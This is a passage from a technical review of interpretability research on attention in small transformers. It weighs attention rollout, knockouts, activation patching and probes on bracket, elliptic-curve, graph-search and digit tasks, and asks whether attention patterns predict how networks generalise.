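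The likely reason is that a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, whether there are two copies or ten. SHAP's attributions may therefore have been accurate for the transformers, which had not learned the additive rule.

### Mixing across layers

The third problem, that a position may hold information about other tokens, starts in the second layer, so a one-layer model doesn't have it.

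Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace weights back to the input. It treats each weight as the share of information that travels along a link. The share that travels along a path is the product of the weights on its links, and the shares of all paths between two positions add up. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout assumes that half of the information stays where it is:

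A_l = ½W_l + ½I

R_l = A_l R_(l−1)

W_l is the attention pattern of layer l, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. R_l is the rollout up to that layer, with R_0 = I.

If position 1 reaches position 3 only through position 2, over two links with weights of 0.9, rollout halves each weight to account for the residual connection and attributes 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20 of position 3 to position 1. Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from one position to another.

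Rollout's assumption about the residual stream can be badly wrong. In the earlier two-layer route for reversing A B C D, neighbours first swap tokens, and positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 then attend to positions 3, 4, 1 and 2. The first output depends entirely on D. But rollout gives all four source positions a weight of 0.25 for every output, because it mixes the original tokens back in at both layers. If the second head copies only what the first one wrote, and the output step reads only what the second head wrote, the tokens mixed back in never reach the output. Multiplying the two attention patterns without the residual share gives the right answer here, but would give a wrong one for a network that does use the original tokens.

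Researchers have tested rollout mainly on natural text, including tasks where grammar determines which word should matter. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which depends on its subject. They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the effect of replacing the word with a blank. They also tried DistilBERT on sentiment. The table gives average rank correlations:

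| Model and comparison | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, blanking out words | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout was much better than raw attention in the last layer of the verb model, but hardly better than raw attention in the first layer, where positions have not yet mixed. On DistilBERT, none of the methods agreed well with gradients. Rollout and flow also gave high weights to misleading nouns. In a sentence beginning "the article on", they gave high weights to both the subject, "article", and a later plural, "systems", although the model got the verb right.

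*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports a harder test on BERT, using sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of a missing word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires the verb "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it was presumably using the cue. Yet raw attention highlighted cue words less than random scores did. Accounting for the lengths of the value vectors helped considerably.

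The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, sets one position's value vectors to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's output changes at another position. Unlike an attention knockout, it leaves the attention weights unchanged. It also accounts for the feed-forward network, which rollout ignores. The researchers used rollout to combine each measure across layers, then compared the results with the effect of blanking out words. The correlation was highest for Value Zeroing, though still low at 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the length-based measure and −0.10 for attention weights.

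Rollout also did poorly in *AtMan* (2023), which compares explanations with labelled answers in a question-answering dataset. Rollout's mean average precision, which is high when a method ranks the labelled words near the top, was 23.1 out of 100, against 73.7 for the method the paper proposes. But the researchers had to adapt rollout to a model that masks later positions, and Abnar and Zuidema had warned that such a mask biases rollout towards the start of the text. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested rollout on a fully synthetic sequence task. The swap-and-copy example suggests it could fail there even with perfectly clear attention patterns.

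Recent work treats rollout more cautiously. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces the fixed half with a share measured in each layer. This should help where a layer mostly passes its input through, though a single share per layer still doesn't show which entries of a vector the next head reads. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms such as "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for what happens to the model's hidden states.

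Averaging over heads, as Abnar and Zuidema do, is another weakness, because it counts a head that has little effect on the output as much as one that has a large effect. The average happens to look sensible in the four-string task, where half the weight falls on each of the two letters that matter. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, recommend learning how much each head should count. They remove parts of a text, record how the model's output changes, and fit a weight for each head so that the weighted attention predicts those changes. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those of methods that need many removals for every new text, and took much less computation.

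Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any new attribution method against a known truth before using it. This is easy on a synthetic task, and the models are small enough that researchers can directly measure the effect of removing each position instead of estimating it from attention.

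## Whether changing the attention weights changes the answer

Two studies from 2026 intervened on small transformers and came to opposite conclusions about whether attention shows which positions matter. Sharma and colleagues found that a network gave nearly all its attention to the bracket that determined the answer, and that blocking this one link reduced accuracy to about chance. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained networks to classify elliptic curves. The network examined most closely gave the most attention to a position that hardly affected its answer, and almost none to the position that affected it most.

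The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they ran different tests on tasks that distribute the evidence differently. In the bracket task, a single position holds the answer, while in the curves the evidence is spread over about 30 positions.

### Blocking the link to the matching bracket

Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings with 20 to 40 bracket types. The second layer put between about 0.98 and 0.997 of its attention on the most recent unclosed opening bracket. When they blocked that link (attention knockout) in the basic network, with 20 types and a maximum depth of 10, accuracy on closing brackets far from their partners fell by 0.967. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

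Four networks trained on harder bracket languages behaved the same way. Subtracting the reported drop from the original accuracy gives the accuracy that remained, which can be compared with guessing the bracket type:

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Attention mass on gold position | Accuracy before | Accuracy after blocking | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
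| 30 | 14 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The random link is a weak control, though. If the gold position has a weight of 0.98, blocking it makes every other weight in the row 50 times larger, whereas blocking a link with a weight of 0.001 changes the others by a tenth of a percent. Information about the bracket type might still have been available from another source, and the answer might have changed because a wrong bracket suddenly had most of the weight. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) recommends matched controls, such as other heads from the same layer for tests that switch off whole heads. A matched link would need a similarly large weight, but a row with 0.98 on one position has no other such link.

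Activation patching fills most of this gap. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket and kept the cases where the network then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They copied states from the original run into the altered one, one position and one stage of the network at a time. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, copying the state after the second attention layer recovered the answer completely. They acknowledge that this had to happen, because the rest of the network computes its prediction from that state alone. Copying the state from any earlier stage at that position recovered almost nothing. This result is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type had not reached that position before the second attention layer brought it there.

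Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial English sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In "the key near the cabinets", for example, the verb must be singular despite the plural noun just before it. Networks trained from four random seeds all reached at least 99.2% accuracy. Blocking the second-layer link from the verb position to the subject reduced the accuracy of three of them to about 50%, which is chance. The fourth did not drop to chance because it had also moved some of the subject's information in the first layer. It failed only when they blocked the link in both layers.

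One bracket network was also an exception. It was about as accurate as the others, but its specialised attention was in the first layer, so someone who examined only the second layer would have missed it. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why training sometimes produces this solution. They also tested the harder languages only on strings like those in training, and they deliberately used sentences without the redundant clues of ordinary English.

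### Depth information in the bracket networks

A probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal states. Sharma and colleagues' probes predicted nesting depth moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 in the basic network. Yet accuracy hardly changed when they deleted the directions the depth probe used. They got a similar result for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Deleting eight directions linked to distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, while deleting eight random directions lowered it by 0.485.

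They conclude that a network can contain readable information without using it. This holds for the directions they deleted from the residual stream, but it doesn't show that the network ignores depth and distance altogether. When they instead removed probe directions from the second layer's queries and keys, attention to the gold position fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The head apparently needs something in those directions to find the right bracket. The probes were trained on states from the end of the network, where the head has already found the bracket.

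Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure to support a finding of no effect. Huang shows that a model that gets nearly everything right can lose confidence without changing its top answer, which accuracy doesn't measure, and recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct answer. This matters less for the knockout because accuracy collapsed there.

### Attention to primes in elliptic curves

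An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many rational solutions, and curves of rank 1 have infinitely many, all built from one solution and a finite set of others. For each prime p, the number a_p is a measure of how far the count of solutions modulo p is from the expected average. The sequence also has entries at composite positions, which can be computed from the entries at primes. For example, a_6 = a_2 × a_3.

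Konda trained 50 transformers, each with two layers and four heads per layer, to tell rank 0 from rank 1 using the first 128 entries. They got about 99% of the curves right. A classical formula, the Mestre-Nagao sum, estimates the rank from the primes up to a bound B:

S = (1 / log B) Σ a_p · (log p) / p

A value near ½ suggests rank 0, and a value near −½ suggests rank 1. The sum includes only primes, so one would expect the networks to attend to them, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads did attend more to primes than to composites.

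Konda then paired rank-0 curves with rank-1 curves and copied the state at one position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run. The patching effect is the share of the difference in output that this recovered, averaged over 200 pairs. The table gives the results for one representative network, with attention weights from one first-layer head. The last column shows the formula's weight on the network's input at each position, which is proportional to (log p)/√p because the network receives a_p divided by 2√p.

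| Prime | Patching effect | Attention weight | (log p)/√p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.74 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.72 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.72 |

The composite positions 9, 25 and 26 also made the top ten, and the prime 11 did not. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that primes matter, but not which primes matter most, and presents this as an example of Jain and Wallace's finding.

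The effects are very small, however. If each of the 31 primes below 128 accounted for an equal share of the answer, each would have an effect of 0.032, and the largest effect in the table is 0.034. Konda lists the averages without margins of error, so it is hard to tell how stable the ranking is. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in an average. If copying a_11 pushed the output strongly towards rank 0 in one pair and away from it in another, that position would look unimportant even though it mattered in both.

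The comparison also sets one head's weights against the effect of changing a whole position. The other three first-layer heads might attend to 31, and the second layer has four more heads. Konda's description also doesn't make clear whether the copied state comes from before or after the first layer's attention. If it comes from after, the summary token that the network uses for its classification has already collected information from position 11, and changing position 11 at that point would not affect that information. The effect could then be low even if the network relies heavily on that position.

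The formula gives 11 slightly more weight than 31, as attention does. Konda found that several neurons in the second feed-forward layer weight the primes almost exactly as the formula does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.997 for three of the five most important neurons. The patching result for 11 is therefore as hard to reconcile with Konda's own account of the network as with the attention weights. However, the formula does not establish the correct weights, because it is a heuristic that separates the two ranks less well than the networks do. The curves come from a mathematical database, so no generating rule fixes the gold positions either.

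### Why the two results differ

In a bracket string, the type of the next closing bracket depends on only one earlier bracket. A network that attends to that bracket can predict the type, but has to guess if it stops attending to it. A curve's rank, by contrast, has a small effect on many entries, so changing one entry shouldn't change the answer much, however closely the network attends to it. Serrano and Smith suspected something similar in 2019, when most of their text classifiers kept their decision after losing the largest attention weight.

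The studies also tested different things. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the position with almost all the attention, and Konda tested whether the order of the weights matches the order of the effects. Konda's test is much harder to pass, since a network could pass the other test perfectly and still fail this one because of trivial differences among positions that barely matter.

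Other recent experiments suggest that concentrated attention is evidence that a head matters, but not proof. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes networks with one sparse and one diffuse attention layer. Patching the sparse layer alone recovered as much of the difference between two inputs as patching both layers. But *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which is about a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, describes two first-layer heads with almost equally concentrated attention. Only one of them had a large effect when the researchers switched it off.

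### Knockouts and the 2019 permutations

The bracket result is compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffling attention weights often left predictions nearly unchanged. Shuffling reassigns all the weights in a row, but in a recurrent network it doesn't cut any word off, because other hidden states can still carry that word's information. In the bracket networks, blocking the link removes the gold position's state from the second-layer sum, and the patching experiment shows that the bracket's type had not already reached the reading position by another route.

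Their search for adversarial attention differs even more from a knockout. The search succeeds if it finds *any* very different set of weights that gives the same prediction, whereas a knockout makes one particular change. Both can succeed in the same network. After the string `([]({}`, the next closing bracket must be round, and the gold position is the second round bracket, at position 4. Suppose the weights on the six positions are as follows, with invented numbers, and that each opening bracket's value vector depends only on its type:

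| | 1: ( | 2: [ | 3: ] | 4: ( | 5: { | 6: } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial weights | 0.980 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| After blocking position 4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The adversarial weights give exactly the same output because positions 1 and 4 hold the same kind of bracket. Knocking out the link to position 4 puts most of the weight on the square bracket, so the network will probably predict a square one. The link is therefore necessary by the knockout test, even though other weights could produce the same answer.

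Serrano and Smith's removals were a closer precedent, since setting a weight to zero and scaling up the others changes the row exactly as blocking a link does. The intervention was the same, so their results probably differed from the bracket results because of the recurrent encoders and the repeated evidence in ordinary text.

### Conflicting results on brackets

Sharma and colleagues' networks were strongly stack-like, but Wen and colleagues had found that attention in trained bracket networks usually is not. A third study agrees with the newer result. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained networks from three seeds and found that the second layer attended most to the most recent unclosed bracket. All three studies used two layers with one head each, but they differed in much else:

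| | Sharma and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Wen and colleagues, main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 20 to 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Maximum depth | 10 to 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Length of training strings | 22 to 512 (basic network) | up to 512 | under 28 |
| Position encoding | Learned | Learned | Linear, or none |
| Vector size | 16 to 64 | 32 | 50 |
| Second-layer attention | Stack-like, with one exception | Stack-like | Mostly not stack-like |

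Friedman and colleagues also replaced the second layer's attention weights with a 1 on the highest-scoring position and 0 everywhere else. The predictions stayed nearly the same, except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. The knockout by Sharma and colleagues showed that the network needs the largest weight, and this replacement showed that it can work without the others in that layer.

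Nobody appears to have varied the differences in the table one at a time, so any explanation of the conflict is conjecture. One plausible explanation is the number of bracket types. The solution with uniform attention keeps a separate entry for each combination of type and depth. With two types and a depth of 4, it needs only 8 entries, which fit in a vector with 50. With 20 types and a depth of 10 it needs 200, and with 40 types and a depth of 18 it needs 720, far more than the 64 entries in Sharma and colleagues' largest vectors. Networks can pack several quantities into the same entries, so this doesn't rule out uniform attention, but copying the type from one bracket may be easier to learn.

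Longer strings could have the same effect. Under uniform attention, each bracket gets at least 1/28 of the attention in Wen and colleagues' training strings but only 1/512 in the longest strings of the other two studies, which makes the relevant bracket harder to detect.

Neither idea explains everything. Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks had stack-like attention with only two bracket types, provided that a start token came first. However, each layer had four heads, and only one of them had to show the pattern for the network to count as stack-like. Wen and colleagues report that attention was typically not stack-like across a wide range of bracket data.

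Position encoding might matter because a head has to identify which of several brackets at the same depth came last. Learned encodings give every position its own vector, which may make this easier. But Wen and colleagues' networks were mostly not stack-like with a linear encoding either, so position information alone isn't enough. Yao and colleagues trained networks on eight bracket types with learned, wave-based and linear encodings. With at least two layers, all three were nearly perfect on strings of the lengths used in training, so accuracy doesn't show which encoding would favour a stack-like pattern.

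The amount of training is another possible explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained their basic network for 500,000 steps, although its attention settled well before the end. The networks that Wen and colleagues trained had apparently not learned the correct parsing procedure. More training or more varied strings might have changed both their procedure and their attention pattern, but no experiment has tested this.

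### Small weights that matter in graph search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes transformers trained to find a path through a graph, a set of points with one-way connections. The input lists the connections in random order, followed by a start and a goal, and the model must output the next point on the path. The main models had six layers with one attention head each, and the best were nearly perfect.

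The researchers changed the weights one at a time. In the last layer, they zeroed each weight used for the answer and recorded whether the score of the network's original answer fell. They then raised each weight to the largest value in its row. In earlier layers, they also checked whether changing a weight altered the important weights in the last layer.

They raised weights as well as removing them because some heads attended strongly to every position except one, and the exception carried the information. Suppose four positions each write to their own entry of the value vector, with weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 and 0.33. A later layer can identify the third position from the gap in the output's third entry. Knocking out the third weight changes it from 0.01 to 0, which barely affects the output. Raising it to match the others makes all four entries 0.25, and the gap disappears. Neither a knockout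 nor a heat map read in the usual way would show that the third position matters.

For each important link, the researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the input it depended on. They combined the links into a proposed algorithm in which each point has a record of the points reachable from it. If the record for point 2 includes point 6, and the record for point 6 includes point 9, attention copies the second record into the first, which then also includes point 9. A record can at most double in size with each layer. The researchers found an unbroken chain of such copies in almost all examples for the trained networks, but not for an untrained one. But they discarded links that didn't fit the proposed algorithm, and they accept that the networks may also use other procedures.

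### What a link carries

Knowing that an attention link is important doesn't tell us what information passes through it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studied transformers that extract one digit of a number N written in base B. The input D is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 83 is 313 in base 5, because 83 = 3 × 25 + 1 × 5 + 3, so the digit for D = 1 is 1. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Here 83/5 is 16.6, which rounds down to 16, and dividing 16 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1.

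Three ten-layer networks reached an average accuracy of 99.83% on new combinations of N and B. Probes could read the quotient, N divided by B to the power D, very accurately from the network's state at the D token. This suggests that the network computes the quotient there and the output positions then read it. Darade and Thorat tested how much the output positions depend on reading the D token by blocking their attention to it:

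| Layers in which the link is blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| First only | 99.83% |
| First two | 73.08% |
| First three | 55.85% |
| Last six | 99.75% |
| Last eight | 91.04% |
| Last nine | 35.06% |
| All ten | 32.06% |

The output evidently depends on the D token, and most of the information it uses from that token arrives in the early layers. Blocking a link in a single layer can be misleading. Blocking it in the first layer alone has no effect, yet accuracy is 91.04% when the link is open in the first two layers and 35.06% when it is open only in the first.

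Darade and Thorat tested what the link carries by leaving it in place and replacing the key and value vectors that the output positions received from the D token with those from another input. If the link carried the quotient, the answer should have changed whenever the other input had a different N, B or D. The networks gave the original answer every time when only N or only B differed, but gave the other input's answer in 99.84% of cases when only D differed. The link therefore carries information about which digit to return, and the quotient at the D token doesn't reach the answer through it.

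In this experiment, someone who combined a heat map with a probe could easily have reached the wrong conclusion, because the heat map would highlight the D token and the probe would detect the quotient there. Replacing keys and value vectors also avoids the sudden redistribution of weight that a knockout causes, although new keys can still shift the weights somewhat. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the networks may still use something like the textbook method at those positions.

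## Whether attention patterns predict behaviour on new inputs

Knockouts and patching test whether an attention pattern helps to produce a network's answer. A pattern that doesn't could still help predict the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for such patterns in the 270 small transformers they had trained to classify bracket strings. They examined each network's attention on strings like those in its training data, then tried to predict from it how the network would classify a kind of string it had never seen.

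Predictions based on attention patterns were often right, even though some of the patterns seem to work against the behaviour they accompany. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can understand a network by predicting what it will do, whether or not the evidence they use plays a causal role.

### Two rules with the same training labels

The networks labelled each string as valid or invalid, and the training labels fitted two rules: correct nesting and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree only about strings with equal totals and incorrect nesting, which Li and colleagues kept out of training:

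| String | Equal counts | Nesting | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Familiar |
| `()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Familiar |
| `)(` | Valid | Invalid | New |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | New |

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. Li and colleagues trained each of these 18 designs 15 times, varying the starting parameters and the order of the training strings. All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

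They then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings, all of which a network should reject if it checks nesting and accept if it compares totals. Of the networks tested, 66 accepted every string, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90%, but only three networks rejected every string. A further 18 one-layer networks accepted the new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. These networks did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors. Many of the remaining networks fell somewhere in between, so describing a network as having learned a particular rule is often an approximation.

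### Heads that track depth

The networks give their answer at an end token after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the attention weights at that position. A string is incorrectly nested if its depth ever drops below zero, and they call the brackets where this happens violations. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every non-violating bracket, or if it gives every violation less.

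Here is an example with the new string `())()(`, in which the third and fifth brackets are violations. The weights are invented, and the rest of each head's attention goes to the start and end tokens:

| | 1: ( | 2: ) | 3: ) | 4: ( | 5: ) | 6: ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation-detecting head | 0.10 | 0.09 | **0.16** | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.09 |
| Sign-matching head | **0.14** | **0.13** | 0.08 | **0.14** | 0.07 | **0.13** |

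A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the violations than to the other brackets. A sign-matching head does this only if the string ends below depth zero, and otherwise gives more weight to the other brackets. In `()))`, where the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2, it would give more weight to the last two brackets, which are the violations. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and therefore ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head gives the violations less weight in these strings. To count as either type, a head must show that type's pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

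Among the networks with depth-tracking heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No first-layer head tracked depth, which makes sense because a first-layer head has to score each bracket before the network can count the preceding brackets.

### Predictions from familiar strings

Li and colleagues predicted that a network with at least one head that tracked depth on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on new ones. In this test, they counted a network as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, but only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. Some of the others may have used nearly uniform attention, which can also solve bracket tasks.

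The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because nesting was common among two-layer networks anyway. With the strongest weight decay, all of them learned it. Li and colleagues therefore also compared depth-tracking heads with other predictors, on networks that they had not used to fit the predictors. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5:

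| Predictor | Random selection of unseen networks | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On a random selection of networks, the training settings were the best predictor, and using them didn't require looking inside a network. Their fall to 0.54 in the last column was almost inevitable, because the networks in each test there had the same depth and weight decay and differed only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The column does show that attention can help distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay.

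None of the attention statistics, which include the largest weight and the attention mass on the last tenth of the string, refers to depth. Unlike a depth-tracking head, they give no reason to expect the nesting rule, yet they predicted it at least as well. Successful prediction therefore doesn't confirm that depth tracking was the relevant feature.

### Heads that suppress the nesting rule

To test whether the patterns had a causal role, Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention. Networks with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the new strings, as one would expect if the heads helped them check nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads instead rejected more of the strings. Their attention had been suppressing the nesting rule, although these networks were more likely to follow it.

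Changing all the heads at once can't isolate the effect of one type, since a network may have other important heads. But Li and colleagues found the same contrast, with smaller effects, when they flattened one head at a time. They also found it when they replaced each head's pattern with its average over the new strings.

A plausible reason is that a sign-matching head directs attention away from the brackets that make a new string invalid. Li and colleagues suspect that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They reject the idea that the heads are useless leftovers from early training, because weight decay, which should help remove leftovers, made these heads more common.

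However, the reversal applies to heads that were sign-matching on the *new* strings, and finding those heads requires running the network on the strings where one wants to predict its behaviour. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. So the experiment doesn't show that the heads behind the actual predictions generally suppress the rule.

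The two ways of sorting give different results partly because some heads behave differently on new strings. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% stopped doing so on new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings were violation-detecting on new ones.

The effect of flattening also depended on the input. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while the effects on new strings were often large. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues infer that finding no effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, since backup mechanisms may compensate for its loss there but fail on other inputs. On this task, the small effect on familiar strings may have a simpler explanation, because uniform attention still lets a network compare the numbers of opening and closing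 brackets, which is enough to classify all of them.

### English questions

Li and colleagues later repeated the study with 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can produce this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are always the same word in the training sentences. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

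The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the network began the question, gave the main clause's auxiliary a weight above 0.2 on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 networks. The reported success rates imply that about 45 of these 59 networks (76%) favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the other 20 (40%). The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings can't explain the gap.

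Flattening the attention of these heads changed the networks' average preference on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the pattern did not measurably support or suppress the rule. Li and colleagues accept that the reversal in the bracket networks shows only that such cases exist.

This experiment is hard to interpret because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in familiar sentences, so a head that simply attends to the first auxiliary would also meet the definition. The attention pattern alone therefore gives little reason to expect one rule rather than the other, even though it turned out to correlate with one of them.

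*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a hypothetical translation model. If all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them could represent either profession or gender. Distinguishing the two requires data that includes female doctors or men who are not doctors.

### Prediction as a standard for explanations

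Li and colleagues defend their approach by taking an instrumentalist view of depth tracking. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold that the aim of science is to predict observations, and that a concept such as the quark may be no more than a convenient variable, whereas realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory refer to things that exist. Li and colleagues claim that treating a network as hierarchical lets them predict what it will do, but they don't insist that they have found the mechanism that checks nesting.

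They draw an analogy with genetics, where researchers learn a great deal by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Editing a single gene is a more direct test, but it can disrupt unrelated processes, which can make it less informative. Attention knockouts have a similar drawback, because blocking one link raises all the other weights in the row.

Other researchers had already proposed judging explanations by prediction. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built ALMANACS, a benchmark that scores explanations of a language model by how much they help a second model predict its behaviour on new inputs. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive, and they judge that attention fails all three tests.

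They offer no experiment to support that rating, only an older complaint that attention heat maps lead to intuitions rather than testable claims. The complaint is fair when someone only displays a heat map. But the claim that networks with depth-tracking heads will usually reject incorrectly nested strings was tested and held up. The rating for prediction is therefore too low, at least for these networks.

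The claim that successful prediction is enough for understanding is harder to accept. On a random selection of networks, the number of layers and the weight decay predicted the rule better than attention did, but few people would say that these settings explain how a network classifies brackets. An instrumentalist can reply that a good explanation has to predict across many conditions, including among networks with identical settings, where attention was still useful. This reply is reasonable, but the general attention statistics also predicted across these conditions, and they don't explain what the networks do.

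### The need for a population

A correlation across 270 networks is of limited use to a developer who has one large model and can't afford to train hundreds of variants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on conditions that may not hold for real models. They also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger networks.

The best reply is that researchers need the population only to establish the connection. They can then use that connection to make predictions for one network at a time, as Li and colleagues did for networks they had not used in fitting. The networks in the population don't have to be near-copies either. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers, spanning four architectures, by whether each used the same internal circuit for a class across image styles, and different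 circuits for different classes. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with at most 0.58 for three standard measures based on activations.

Researchers have to train and test the 48 classifiers before they know whether the score works. For the largest language models, they would have to assume that a connection established in smaller models also holds.

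### Transfer to other networks

A correlation can also disappear when the networks come from a different training process. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the training data for the same bracket task. They estimated how tightly each training string constrains the parameters of a network that follows one rule or the other, because training tends to favour solutions that leave the parameters more freedom. They then added strings that should make one of the rules less attractive, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

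| Training data | Average share of new strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

The "almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Both rules reject them, so their labels don't favour either rule. Yet all 100 networks trained with them followed the equal-count rule. If networks like these still developed depth-tracking heads, every prediction based on those heads would be wrong.

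The depth-tracking heads still had some predictive value for combinations of depth and weight decay that Li and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and a similar approach worked on English questions. But the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when only the settings were new, and a change in the training data may be a bigger shift. Researchers can repeat the test on small networks with little compute whenever the training process changes. A causal account would be more useful, because it could give a reason to expect the connection to hold or fail, whereas a correlation has to be checked each time.

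### Single predictions

Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter was about explaining why a network gives a particular answer. Knowing that a network has a depth-tracking head doesn't faithfully explain why it rejected `())(`, because the head may have had no influence on that answer, or may even have pushed the network towards accepting the string.

The best reply is that a rule covers individual cases. A network that compares totals, for example, accepts `)(` because the string has one bracket of each type. Li and colleagues aim for this kind of description, which states the procedure a network follows but not how its parts carry it out. The reply works for the 66 networks that accepted every new string. It works much less well for a network that rejects 60% of them. That network counts as following the nesting rule but breaks it on the other 40%, and the rule can't explain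 which strings those are.

Predicting single answers may require features that a model uses. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether the language model Llama 3 8B would answer individual questions correctly after changes to the questions, such as added typing errors. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two bounds. They trained the same kind of simple predictor on internal states that the model uses to carry the result of this comparison and on states that don't carry it. With typing errors, the predictor scored 0.86 on the first set of states and 0.60 on the second, where guessing scores 0.5.

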